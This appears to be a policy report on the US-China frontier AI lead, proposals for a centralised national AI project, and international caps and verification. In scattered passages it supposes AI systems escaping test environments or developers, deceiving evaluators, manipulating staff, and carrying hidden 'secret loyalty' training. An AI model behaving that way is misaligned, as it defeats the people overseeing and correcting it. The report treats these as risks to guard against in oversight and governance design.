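Ideas also spread between developers. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Other developers produced reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. Knowing that something works saves a follower from paying for failed experiments. Followers can also wait to buy specialised data and practice tasks, which often sell for much less a few months after American developers buy them at a premium. Spies can also steal model weights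 or methods.

Chinese developers use a lot of American hardware. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented overseas computing supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

Most of these methods help a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it. To get ahead, Chinese developers would have to find better techniques faster than their rivals. Epoch sees no reason to expect that from companies with less compute, because testing techniques also takes compute. A slowdown that let China catch up would therefore not automatically let it pull ahead.

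### If the United States restricted compute or automated research

In ChinaTalk's first scenario, American developers face limits on either their compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would then lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it.

Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so the lead depends on the ratio between the two sides' compute. The institute's figures imply that a sixteenfold advantage, or four doublings, would by itself produce a 13-month lead, so each doubling is worth about 3¼ months. If American developers gave up half their compute, the ratio would fall from 16 to 8, and the lead from compute alone would fall from 13 months to 9¾. If drafting still halved that lead, the observed lead would drop from 6½ months to just under 5. Giving up three-quarters of their compute would leave American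 developers a little over three months ahead.

This arithmetic assumes that the past relation between compute and capability continues, that drafting keeps recovering half the lead, and that both sides' compute grows at the same rate after the cut. The result also depends on the starting ratio. With the ninefold advantage that Parrack gives, halving American compute would leave a lead of about three and a half months. A permanent freeze would be much riskier than a one-off cut, because every later doubling of Chinese compute would take off another 3¼ months, before allowing for drafting. If the ratio started at 16 to 1, four doublings would make the two sides' compute equal.

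The effect of limits on automated research is harder to estimate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI, WPXI reports. If a rule returned American developers to their old speed while Chinese developers reached the doubled speed, a lead of 6½ months of work at the old speed would disappear in 6½ months. If Chinese developers also stayed at the old speed, the lead would hold. The first case looks unlikely soon, because Chinese developers have fewer chips and weaker models for automating research, but a regulator would have to watch for it.

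In November, Anthropic tried a much smaller slowdown, delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is a quarter of a six-month lead, but the American lead shrinks by less than that because it depends on whichever American company is in front, and the others kept going. Smaller-scale research inside Anthropic also continued and will make up some of the time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

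### If developers delayed their releases

In the second scenario, American developers keep training at full speed but hold finished models back for longer to test them. ChinaTalk argues that a six-month delay, though nearly as long as the lead itself, wouldn't use it up, because Chinese developers would also wait six months longer for new models to learn from. If learning from American models saves them about six months, the lead may hardly change.

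How true this is depends on how much later the Chinese models would arrive. The table starts from a gap of 6½ months and adds a six-month delay, on the assumption that American developers previously released models as soon as they finished them.

| Chinese model arrives | Gap from the day the American model is finished | Gap from the day it is released |
|---|---|---|
| No later than before | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |
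| 3 months later | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 6 months later | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |

Even in the first row, the gap in what each side has built stays the same, because American developers never stopped working. ChinaTalk expects the delay to preserve and perhaps widen that gap. The bottom row would mean that nearly all the benefit Chinese developers get from drafting depended on new American releases.

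The middle of the table seems more realistic than the bottom. A delay on the scale of the bottom row requires that nobody steals the unreleased model or learns how it works, no early customer resells access to it, and Chinese developers can't make up the difference with their own research. It also requires that those developers have little left to learn from models already on sale, which is doubtful for companies that were still collecting millions of answers in 2026.

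A narrower public gap also has drawbacks. If national power depends on how widely businesses and agencies use AI, as Chessen and Martell argue, an unreleased model adds little to it. Elbaum suggests giving the Pentagon exclusive access before the public release, which would protect the military advantage but do nothing for the economic one. ChinaTalk says that delaying releases isn't pacing, since capabilities keep growing. A model that escapes its developer's control during internal use is dangerous whether or not customers can buy it. Delaying releases gives up the least of the lead, but it also does the least about the danger that led Amodei to call for a slowdown.

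### Why the lead might be smaller or shorter-lived

China may have models that outsiders haven't seen. ChinaTalk's two-month correction includes hidden progress only by American developers, and it would cancel out if Chinese developers began to hold their models back for as long. Epoch notes that Alibaba has been leaning towards closed releases, which give outsiders less to examine. Still, a secret model good enough to lead the world would need a very large cluster of advanced chips, and Chinese companies complain publicly of a shortage. Chinese developers could plausibly be hiding a few months of progress, but they are much less likely to be hiding a lead over the United States.

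Chips could also keep arriving through third countries. Since 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department has required licences to supply overseas data centres that give Chinese companies more than a small cluster's worth of computing. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters make up a third of the compute China can use for frontier training. Each tenth of this rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's supply of frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so the six months in the title would require stopping roughly half. The rule exempts computing used only for recommendation systems, officials will decide licences case by case, and middlemen might rent capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The delay is also measured in compute, and drafting would make the gain in model capability smaller.

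The rule already seems to be having some effect. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's next flagship model is late. It also cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who told Reuters that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing.

The gains from AI-automated research may compound. A developer with better models and more chips can run more AI researchers to help build the next model. Epoch thinks this could widen the American lead even if the compute gap stayed fixed. If so, a slowdown would set the United States back further than the calculations above suggest, because it would also give up progress that later research would have built on. ChinaTalk's arithmetic extrapolates from a period when people did nearly all the research, so it is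 least reliable for the situation a slowdown is meant to address.

Chinese dependence on American technology may also fall. Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), and Zhipu and DeepSeek are building systems with Huawei. Domestic supply is still poor. CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer, has started to produce advanced memory, but only about a fifth of it is usable. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 is "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years and is unsure after that. Cutting off distillation might reduce the dependence sooner by forcing Chinese developers to build the training methods they have so far been able to skip.

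ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China in order to regulate. That is reasonable for a delay of a few months, but harder to defend for limits that last several years. Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that without an international agreement, American rules could put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

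Better estimates of the lead may not persuade officials to slow down. Some people in Washington told Qian, who wrote *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that they wanted a larger lead before slowing down. She asked them how large it would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks they are also worried about China's engineers, electricity and data, none of which can make up for missing chips in the short run.

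## Should a government take frontier AI into a single national project?

A centralised national project is one state-controlled programme that takes over a country's frontier AI development. Some Americans who want a lead over China think the United States will need such a project, because private companies race each other and probably can't keep out Chinese spies. Others want the same lead but think a takeover would slow the research or give a few people too much power. Two proposals brought the idea into American policy debate in 2024. Both compared AI to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

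### The proposals of 2024

"The Project," an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, describes a national AI project, mainly as a forecast. He expects that by 2027 or 2028 officials will see that AI companies are close to superintelligence and will refuse to leave its development to them. The government could work with developers as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without employing the researchers itself. The companies might merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

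Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of theft is almost reason enough for a single national project. If Chinese intelligence made stealing the weights its top priority, he doubts any private company could stop it. Protecting them would take guarded data centres, constant monitoring of staff and limits on their freedom to leave. He also objects to a chief executive commanding what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. Competing companies would struggle to slow down together when safety problems appeared, and he thinks regulators would be too slow for a situation that changes every week. He admits a government project might not be competent either.

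The second proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members voted for the report. The commission recommended that Congress let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission offered no specific investment strategy.

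Neither step would by itself merge the companies or take away their model weights. A government could do both just by becoming a very large customer. The recommendation also leaves open who would command the programme and how anyone would decide whether a system was safe.

Aschenbrenner calls a government project inevitable. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note from the research group Forethought, disputes this. It agrees that the government will want a large role but points out that contracts and partnerships can provide one. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, though not necessarily to one. If market revenue is more than twice the cost of training a system, two developers can split it and both cover their costs.

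### What exists so far

As of late 2026, several separately owned companies still develop American frontier AI. Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, to push the government to act. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 did not lead to a government takeover, but his forecast has more than a year left.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the programme closest in name to the commission's proposal. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". It puts the U.S. Department of Energy in charge of a shared platform of supercomputers, government datasets and AI models for scientific work on problems such as fusion energy and new materials. The department wants the mission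 to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

The order falls far short of a takeover. Companies join through research partnerships, with rules on who owns the results. The order doesn't merge them, claim their weights or stop them from training their own models. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* noted that it also set no budget. However, the platform must be able to support large-scale model training, so it could give the government some of the computing and expertise that a later national project would need.

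### How well the Manhattan Project fits

| | Manhattan Project | American frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the goal | Congress as a whole, and even the vice-president, did not know | Developers announce the goal, and a commission recommended racing for it in a public report |
| Private ownership | Companies ran plants under contract, but the state owned the bomb | Companies own the models and sell access to them |
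| Competitors | One American programme, with Britain as a partner and a weak German rival | Several American developers, with Chinese ones about half a year behind |
| Civilian use | Private nuclear power came more than a decade later | The public used the technology before most officials paid it much attention |

A government could hide its methods, its progress and its plans for using AI, but not its ambition to develop frontier AI. China would therefore have time to respond, unlike Germany and Japan during the Second World War, which hardly knew about the Manhattan Project.

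Companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never hold a finished one, so Aschenbrenner calls his version of a national project unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction. He expects civilian uses to follow once the danger has passed, as Boeing's 707 airliner followed its B-47 and B-52 bombers. But civilian AI products came first, so a national project would have to take the best models away from people who already use them, or leave companies selling weaker ones.

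Armies depend on many technologies that never went through a Manhattan Project. Electricity, steel and computing stayed largely in private hands, and governments kept secret only the last steps that turned them into weapons. If a frontier model needs a lot of extra work before it has military use, officials can protect that work and leave the model alone. The atomic bomb is a better comparison if a model is dangerous as soon as somebody runs it, for example because it can break into well-defended networks. Frontier models come closest to this in cyber capability, which prompted the strongest American intervention so far.

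### Control without a takeover

The US government has pressured Anthropic twice in 2026 without taking ownership of it. The first case arose from a clash with the Pentagon over military use of the company's models. In March the department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). A company with this label can lose government business, and perhaps the business of other defence contractors. The label gives officials leverage over the terms of sale but no control over how the company trains its models.

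The second intervention went further. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model publicly, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for every customer.

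Anthropic believed the government had learnt of a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and called the problem narrow. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Cybersecurity News (2026) attributes the original warnings to Amazon executives and to reviewers at the National Security Agency.

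Two weeks later Commerce allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026), and on 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what had changed, particularly for foreigners' access. It also reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, and that the government's role in checking models before release remained unsettled.

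So officials can take a frontier model off the market in an evening without owning the company that made it. This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument, at least for releases, that only a government project can put someone other than a chief executive in charge. It doesn't answer his worry about what happens inside a company, since the order left Anthropic's American staff free to use the models and train new ones. The order was also a crude way to govern, because it gave no detailed reasons and was therefore hard for anyone to check. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts", a position in which it has an obvious interest.

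The order also showed, on a small scale, how a classified project would affect staffing. Security clearances generally require US citizenship, and American developers employ many foreign researchers. A national project would have to make exceptions for them or do without them, and some would probably take what they know to other countries.

### How a careful project would work

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the US government takes over frontier AI development and asks how to make this less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it would be wise. The government might use the Defense Production Act, which allows the President to make companies accept defence contracts and to control the supply of essential materials. A president who used the Act to claim most of the advanced chips could in effect end frontier training anywhere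 else, though it's disputed whether the Act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

Hastings-Woodhouse would divide control of the project. A civilian board of technical experts, with powers granted by Congress, would decide whether the project could train a larger model or start using a new one internally, judging only whether doing so was technically safe. The President and other policymakers would decide how to use the systems and how to negotiate with rivals. The President could also halt any training run.

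One of her models for the board is the agency that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. It has up to five members, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, and no more than three can come from one party. She wants a supermajority for the most serious decisions. If that meant two-thirds, a full board would need four votes, so members of one party could not decide alone. This safeguard would be weaker if the President could dismiss members who voted no.

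Suppose an engineer notices that a model in training is trying to break out of its test environment. Under the proposed rules, even a junior engineer could have the run stopped by contacting one person on duty, who has no dealings with the model and so can't be manipulated by it. Within an hour, the engineer might have to justify the halt to the project's auditors and to a separate team that only estimates risk. If they found the concern credible, they would pass it to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether training could resume.

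Planned checks would take place before training, after its main stage, before internal use, and before the model was given any new access to data or systems. At each check, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for systems much more capable than those of 2025, so her rules would probably lead to pauses. Pauses would be hard to reconcile with the commission's idea of a programme "dedicated to racing", and a government that adopted both proposals would have to decide which took priority.

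Her security plan includes data centres with no outside connection, whistleblower protections, and prepared responses to stolen weights, threats of war and an attempted coup by people inside the project. A team outside the secret core, working under looser clearance rules, would develop ways to verify international agreements and could collaborate with other countries. This is meant to keep it possible for the United States to switch from racing to a negotiated limit.

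Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless project could do more damage than the present arrangement. It might have more computing power than any one company has now, and its staff might play down the risks to please their superiors. It might also misjudge its rivals. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious than it should have been. She therefore proposes that a separate office track China's progress, since the people building the system could use an exaggerated threat to justify going faster.

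### One project or several?

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and closer access to government protection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that stopping a determined state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. But officials could give that help to several companies, or require all of them to meet a high security standard. A single project would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more buildings and staff to protect than the separate companies do. Forethought expects a merger to be better at stopping weaker thieves than at stopping China, which is highly skilled and would have the strongest motive.

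The argument for a single project from domestic competition is stronger. If a single project stopped, the whole American frontier would stop, which didn't happen when Anthropic alone delayed its training run. But a law that set the same limit for every company could achieve much the same thing, if Congress could write a good one. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Forethought warns that a project founded to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a larger lead.

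China's reaction could cancel out much of that larger lead. At about 3¼ months per doubling of compute, merging five equally large American developers would add about seven and a half months, before allowing for what Chinese developers recover by copying. If China merged five equal developers of its own, the gain would disappear. Forethought also thinks that China might try harder to steal the weights, or interfere with the project by blockading Taiwan. Aschenbrenner hopes to calm other countries by sharing the peaceful benefits and promising not to use superintelligence offensively against them. They would have to trust that promise from a project whose purpose was to get ahead of them. (A multinational project, which Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches, would be a different way to reassure them.)

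The sharpest disagreement is about concentrated power. Aschenbrenner fears that the head of a private company could use superintelligence to overthrow the US government. He would rather trust the checks that have restrained armies for centuries, including generals' refusal to obey illegal orders. Forethought worries that a single project would make a coup easier because no other Western developer would have comparable systems, and the project would have little commercial reason to share its best ones. Fewer outside experts could detect a secret loyalty, which is hidden training that makes a model serve a particular person. The project and the government would also be too close to remain separate centres of power.

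Forethought's argument is stronger, partly because of a point Aschenbrenner makes himself. He says a chief executive wouldn't need employees' help with a coup, since AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true in government. Officers can refuse illegal orders only if the orders still pass through them, and a president who controlled the only advanced AI project might not need many officers. If several companies had advanced AI, any of them might still attempt a coup or help a president attempt one, but the others could resist or at least raise the alarm.

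A national project might improve oversight in some ways. American government programmes answer to inspectors general, who can demand records, and to congressional auditors. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either has the technical knowledge to judge a frontier model, and suggests a special inspector general for the project. The deeper problem is that the government would develop the system, use it and judge whether it was safe. Her board is meant to keep the safety judgement separate, but it would be reviewing a project that the President had probably called vital to national survival. An outside regulator of several companies has an easier job, because it can compare them and doesn't need any particular one to succeed.

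Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether one project would be better than several, and guesses that it would be worse because it would concentrate power. It also describes arrangements in between. A central project could do only the main training and safety tests, then pass its models to competing companies to adapt and sell. Alternatively, companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

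The second arrangement looks like the better starting point. It gives the government a way to make every developer stop, and the government could also help protect developers against theft, without any single group holding all the best systems. It would also be easier to reverse, since a government can repeal a licensing rule, but nobody has explained convincingly how a government would force a very powerful project to respect its limits. The argument for a takeover becomes stronger if separate companies prove impossible to protect or regulate. But a government that can't regulate a handful of companies well would probably also struggle to run a single national project.

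## What forms could international cooperation take?

International cooperation on frontier AI could range from warning other states when something goes wrong to jointly owning a laboratory. Between those extremes, governments could share safety research, agree on common tests, or limit what their developers may train. More ambitious arrangements require each state to reveal more and give up more control over its own companies.

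### Warnings, shared science and common tests

Incident warnings are the least demanding form of cooperation. In September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of certain AI-related national security incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American developer and started attacking Chinese banks, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick message explaining what had escaped and how to block it could prevent retaliation without revealing how the developer trained the agents. But a government that had launched an attack could send the same message, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on what evidence to include.

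States could also notify each other of large training runs before anything goes wrong. *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. Both could keep building more capable models. This suits rivals who each doubt that a short lead would last, because it spares them damaging surprises. But a leading state that expects a short lead to become permanent would lose by giving notice.

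Scientific cooperation requires more openness. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that America's lead in safety tests and safeguards is far from guaranteed, since Chinese researchers have been inventive with much less computing power, and that both countries would therefore gain from sharing their findings. China also has four years' experience of making companies register and test their models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI, but warns that cooperation between rivals carries risks. These depend largely on the subject. Sharing a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its testers reveals little, whereas tests for dangerous biological capabilities are harder to share safely. Some safety research also makes models more useful, which helps a rival compete.

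Common tests would let governments compare results, and the United States and China already share some concerns. A Chinese standards committee's safety framework, which is only guidance, covers models that deceive evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms when a company serves the public in mainland China, but neither country requires developers to give independent evaluators continuing access during training. The two governments could probably agree on a list of tests sooner than on who may run them or whether the tests apply to models that a company uses only internally.

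### A cap on training

The most detailed proposal for a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose postponing superintelligence until developers are on track to make it safe, possibly for decades.

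Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. Other states would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join because they estimate that a pause by the two leading countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years before others caught up.

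One possible international agreement would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The cap is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

Nobody could keep computing power equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. (Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.) If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is a generous assumption, somebody with 16 of them could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, and so could avoid the monitoring fairly easily. Reaching the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ would take about two years.

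That protection would weaken if algorithms kept improving. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² operations would match one of 10²⁴ operations from a little over four years earlier, and 16 chips could complete it in a week. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They think the ban is enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. They cite restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents, but unlike a bomb designer, who eventually needs rare materials, an AI researcher can test many ideas on a few ordinary chips.

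Coalition members would deny chips to states outside the agreement. They could punish violations with sanctions and, in serious cases, take other steps to disrupt a project, so the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on would remain.

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would mean giving up useful AI, ceding the American lead and exposing sensitive information. It would also create surveillance powers that governments could abuse, although they think an unrestricted race would concentrate power even more. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these drawbacks. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller, or that a few years of safety work would be enough, has good reason to prefer a milder limit. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for their plan is missing, and suggest building up to the agreement in stages.

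### How a cap could end

Before they sign an agreement, governments will want to know how they can get out of it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to a cap on training computation, and asks when they should raise it. He looked at arms control and environmental treaties, including the main nuclear ones, and found that none sets conditions under which the whole treaty would end. They mostly deal with a member that wants to leave early.

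Finke argues that a condition for lifting a cap on AI development should, above all, track the real level of risk. He ranks respect for national sovereignty next, then ease of checking, then precedent. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it could arrive before the danger has passed, and developers could use the wait to prepare for rapid development afterwards. A council of experts might judge the risk better, but governments may not want to be bound by its opinion. Years without accidents would be weak evidence of safety, because the models in use would be less capable than those the cap prevented. Somebody who wanted to keep the cap could also stage an accident.

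Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

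A government that wants the cap to end can reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Four months' notice may also be too short if the departing state already has the data centres, because it could switch its chips from serving users to training as soon as the notice expired. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem in their own plan. They say that if existing chips and chip factories were destroyed, a state might need a decade or more to break out, but they want to keep today's AI available.

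The historical record on withdrawal from arms control treaties is mixed. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members still don't recognise it. Finke would leave out a withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty let members give two years' notice once most of its term had passed. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits on warships lapsed at the end of 1936.

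### How could each side check?

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Satellite images, electricity records, sales data and ordinary espionage can already locate most large clusters. New chips are the easiest to track. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item under nuclear export controls. He suggests registering every advanced chip under a unique ID, then auditing owners at random.

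Chips already sold are harder to find. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Southeast Asia has become a major smuggling hub, and that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia import far more AI chips than the size of their economies would suggest. An owner who has hidden chips from American export officials is unlikely to declare them to an inspector. A full inventory would also show a rival how much computing power a country has and where it is, including whatever its armed forces use.

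The next step is to inspect data centres and other AI sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple methods would achieve a lot. Inspectors could work alongside staff, question them, search company data and examine the hardware, much as inspectors do in banks and nuclear power plants. These methods need no new technology, but they do need permission, and a visitor who walks around a data centre can learn where a state's bottlenecks are, how quickly it could mobilise its computing power and which buildings do national security work.

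Disputes over inspections have prevented agreements before. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect sites in person, while the Soviet Union worried about spies. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. War on the Rocks concludes that how much uncertainty a government will accept is a political choice, which better instruments cannot settle.

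Inspectors then have to work out what the chips were doing, especially whether they were training a new model or running an existing one. Power use, network traffic and operating logs give some indication, provided nobody has tampered with them. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. Ideally, chips would produce tamper-proof records showing that a run had stayed within the rules without revealing the data or the method. Scher and colleagues say this technology still needs work, so inspectors would at first need continuous physical access. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), whose paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* has American and Chinese contributors, discuss checks based on oversight,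 proofs and infrastructure, and say these vary in maturity. Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up the research so that the option exists if needed.

Even bare compliance reports can leak secrets. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a series of them might show how often a developer runs experiments or how frequently a country's chips fail. A rival could combine the reports with hiring data and satellite images, then reanalyse everything in a few years with better AI. As a safeguard, the article proposes letting the inspected state check exactly what information leaves the site, but says nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

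Whistleblowers could report things that no chip record would show, such as a hidden site or banned research on a small cluster. Scher and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes and interviews with researchers. Some national laws already bar employers from retaliating against employees who report dangers, but these laws do little for an engineer whose own government is breaking the agreement. A Chinese engineer who told an international body about a state programme would risk prison, as would an American with a security clearance. The agreement would have to make such reports legal in every member state and offer refuge to whistleblowers who needed it. Because a whistleblower could reveal almost anything, governments would probably insist on a channel that accepted only evidence of violations.

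The low cap that Scher and colleagues prefer leaves a wider safety margin than a cap near the current frontier, but it is much harder to police. A frontier training run needs a huge facility, which would be hard to hide for long. But on the same generous assumption as before, about 400 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a month. They would have cost roughly $12 million in 2025 and would draw about half a megawatt, too little to make the building that housed them stand out.

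### Plan A: open the research

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, proposed Plan A, under which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly and let each other see all their AI research. If one side disliked something the other was doing, the two would discuss it and perhaps ban it.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a radical form of openness. Roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run any experiment a researcher could run. Model weights would remain inaccessible, even to the researchers, and customers' data would stay private.

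Cotra works at METR, which had just spent months studying whether four American companies could lose control of their models. METR's staff had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, and they couldn't make open-ended requests, such as asking for a detailed description of a company's training process. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact them. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything it had learnt.

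She thinks open research would solve much of this. Outsiders could notice dangers nobody had thought to ask about, and researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and the motive to find faults, could point out violations as they happened. It would also be much harder to train a secret loyalty into a model. But she expects companies to resist because they would lose very valuable intellectual property, and the United States would give up a large part of its lead. She thinks a more limited system of outside auditors is more likely, and calls METR's work a prototype for "Plan A- or B+".

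Cotra's claim that checking compliance would be almost trivial under Plan A holds for research inside the open system, but not for a secret laboratory, which could read everyone else's work and publish none of its own. Governments would still have to find the chips, and they might even have to control them more tightly, because open research would spread the algorithmic improvements that Scher and colleagues want to stop. Plan A would make verification easier in one respect, because developers have less to fear from inspectors when their methods are already public.

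### Joint projects

In a joint project, states would own or run the AI system together, which goes further than sharing rules or research. Three proposals differ widely on how this could work.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model that builds on existing companies. People, funds and governments around the world would buy shares in one or more AGI developers. The host country would promise not to nationalise these companies, but could still regulate them and block unsafe products. In Bostrom's example, a single foreign country might own as much as 20%, and different classes of shares would carry different numbers of votes. Bostrom hopes that rivals with a stake in the profits would have less reason to race or turn to sabotage.

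The Oxford Martin School has published a blueprint for a partnership of middle-sized powers, countries that would struggle on their own to keep up with the United States or China. Belfield proposes that the United States lead a partnership with its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and eventually absorb the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries.

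| | Open global investment | Middle-power partnership | US-led allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Companies guard their own work, with the host's help | Several governments must build and share protection | Training moves to a few heavily guarded sites |
| Power sharing | Shareholders vote, but the host state keeps the last word | Members could share control fairly evenly | Allies take part, but Washington leads |
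| Speed | Can start at once | Members have to catch up first | Belfield expects years or decades |
| Excluded states | China can invest, but may still build its own system | Both leading powers might try to slow a serious competitor | China faces a larger rival bloc |

A project with many members is harder to keep secure. Bostrom doubts that a United Nations project, with staff from nearly 200 countries, could keep its secrets. A dozen allies that already share intelligence would find secrecy easier. The middle powers would also be vulnerable because most of their advanced chips would be American designs, which Washington could withhold.

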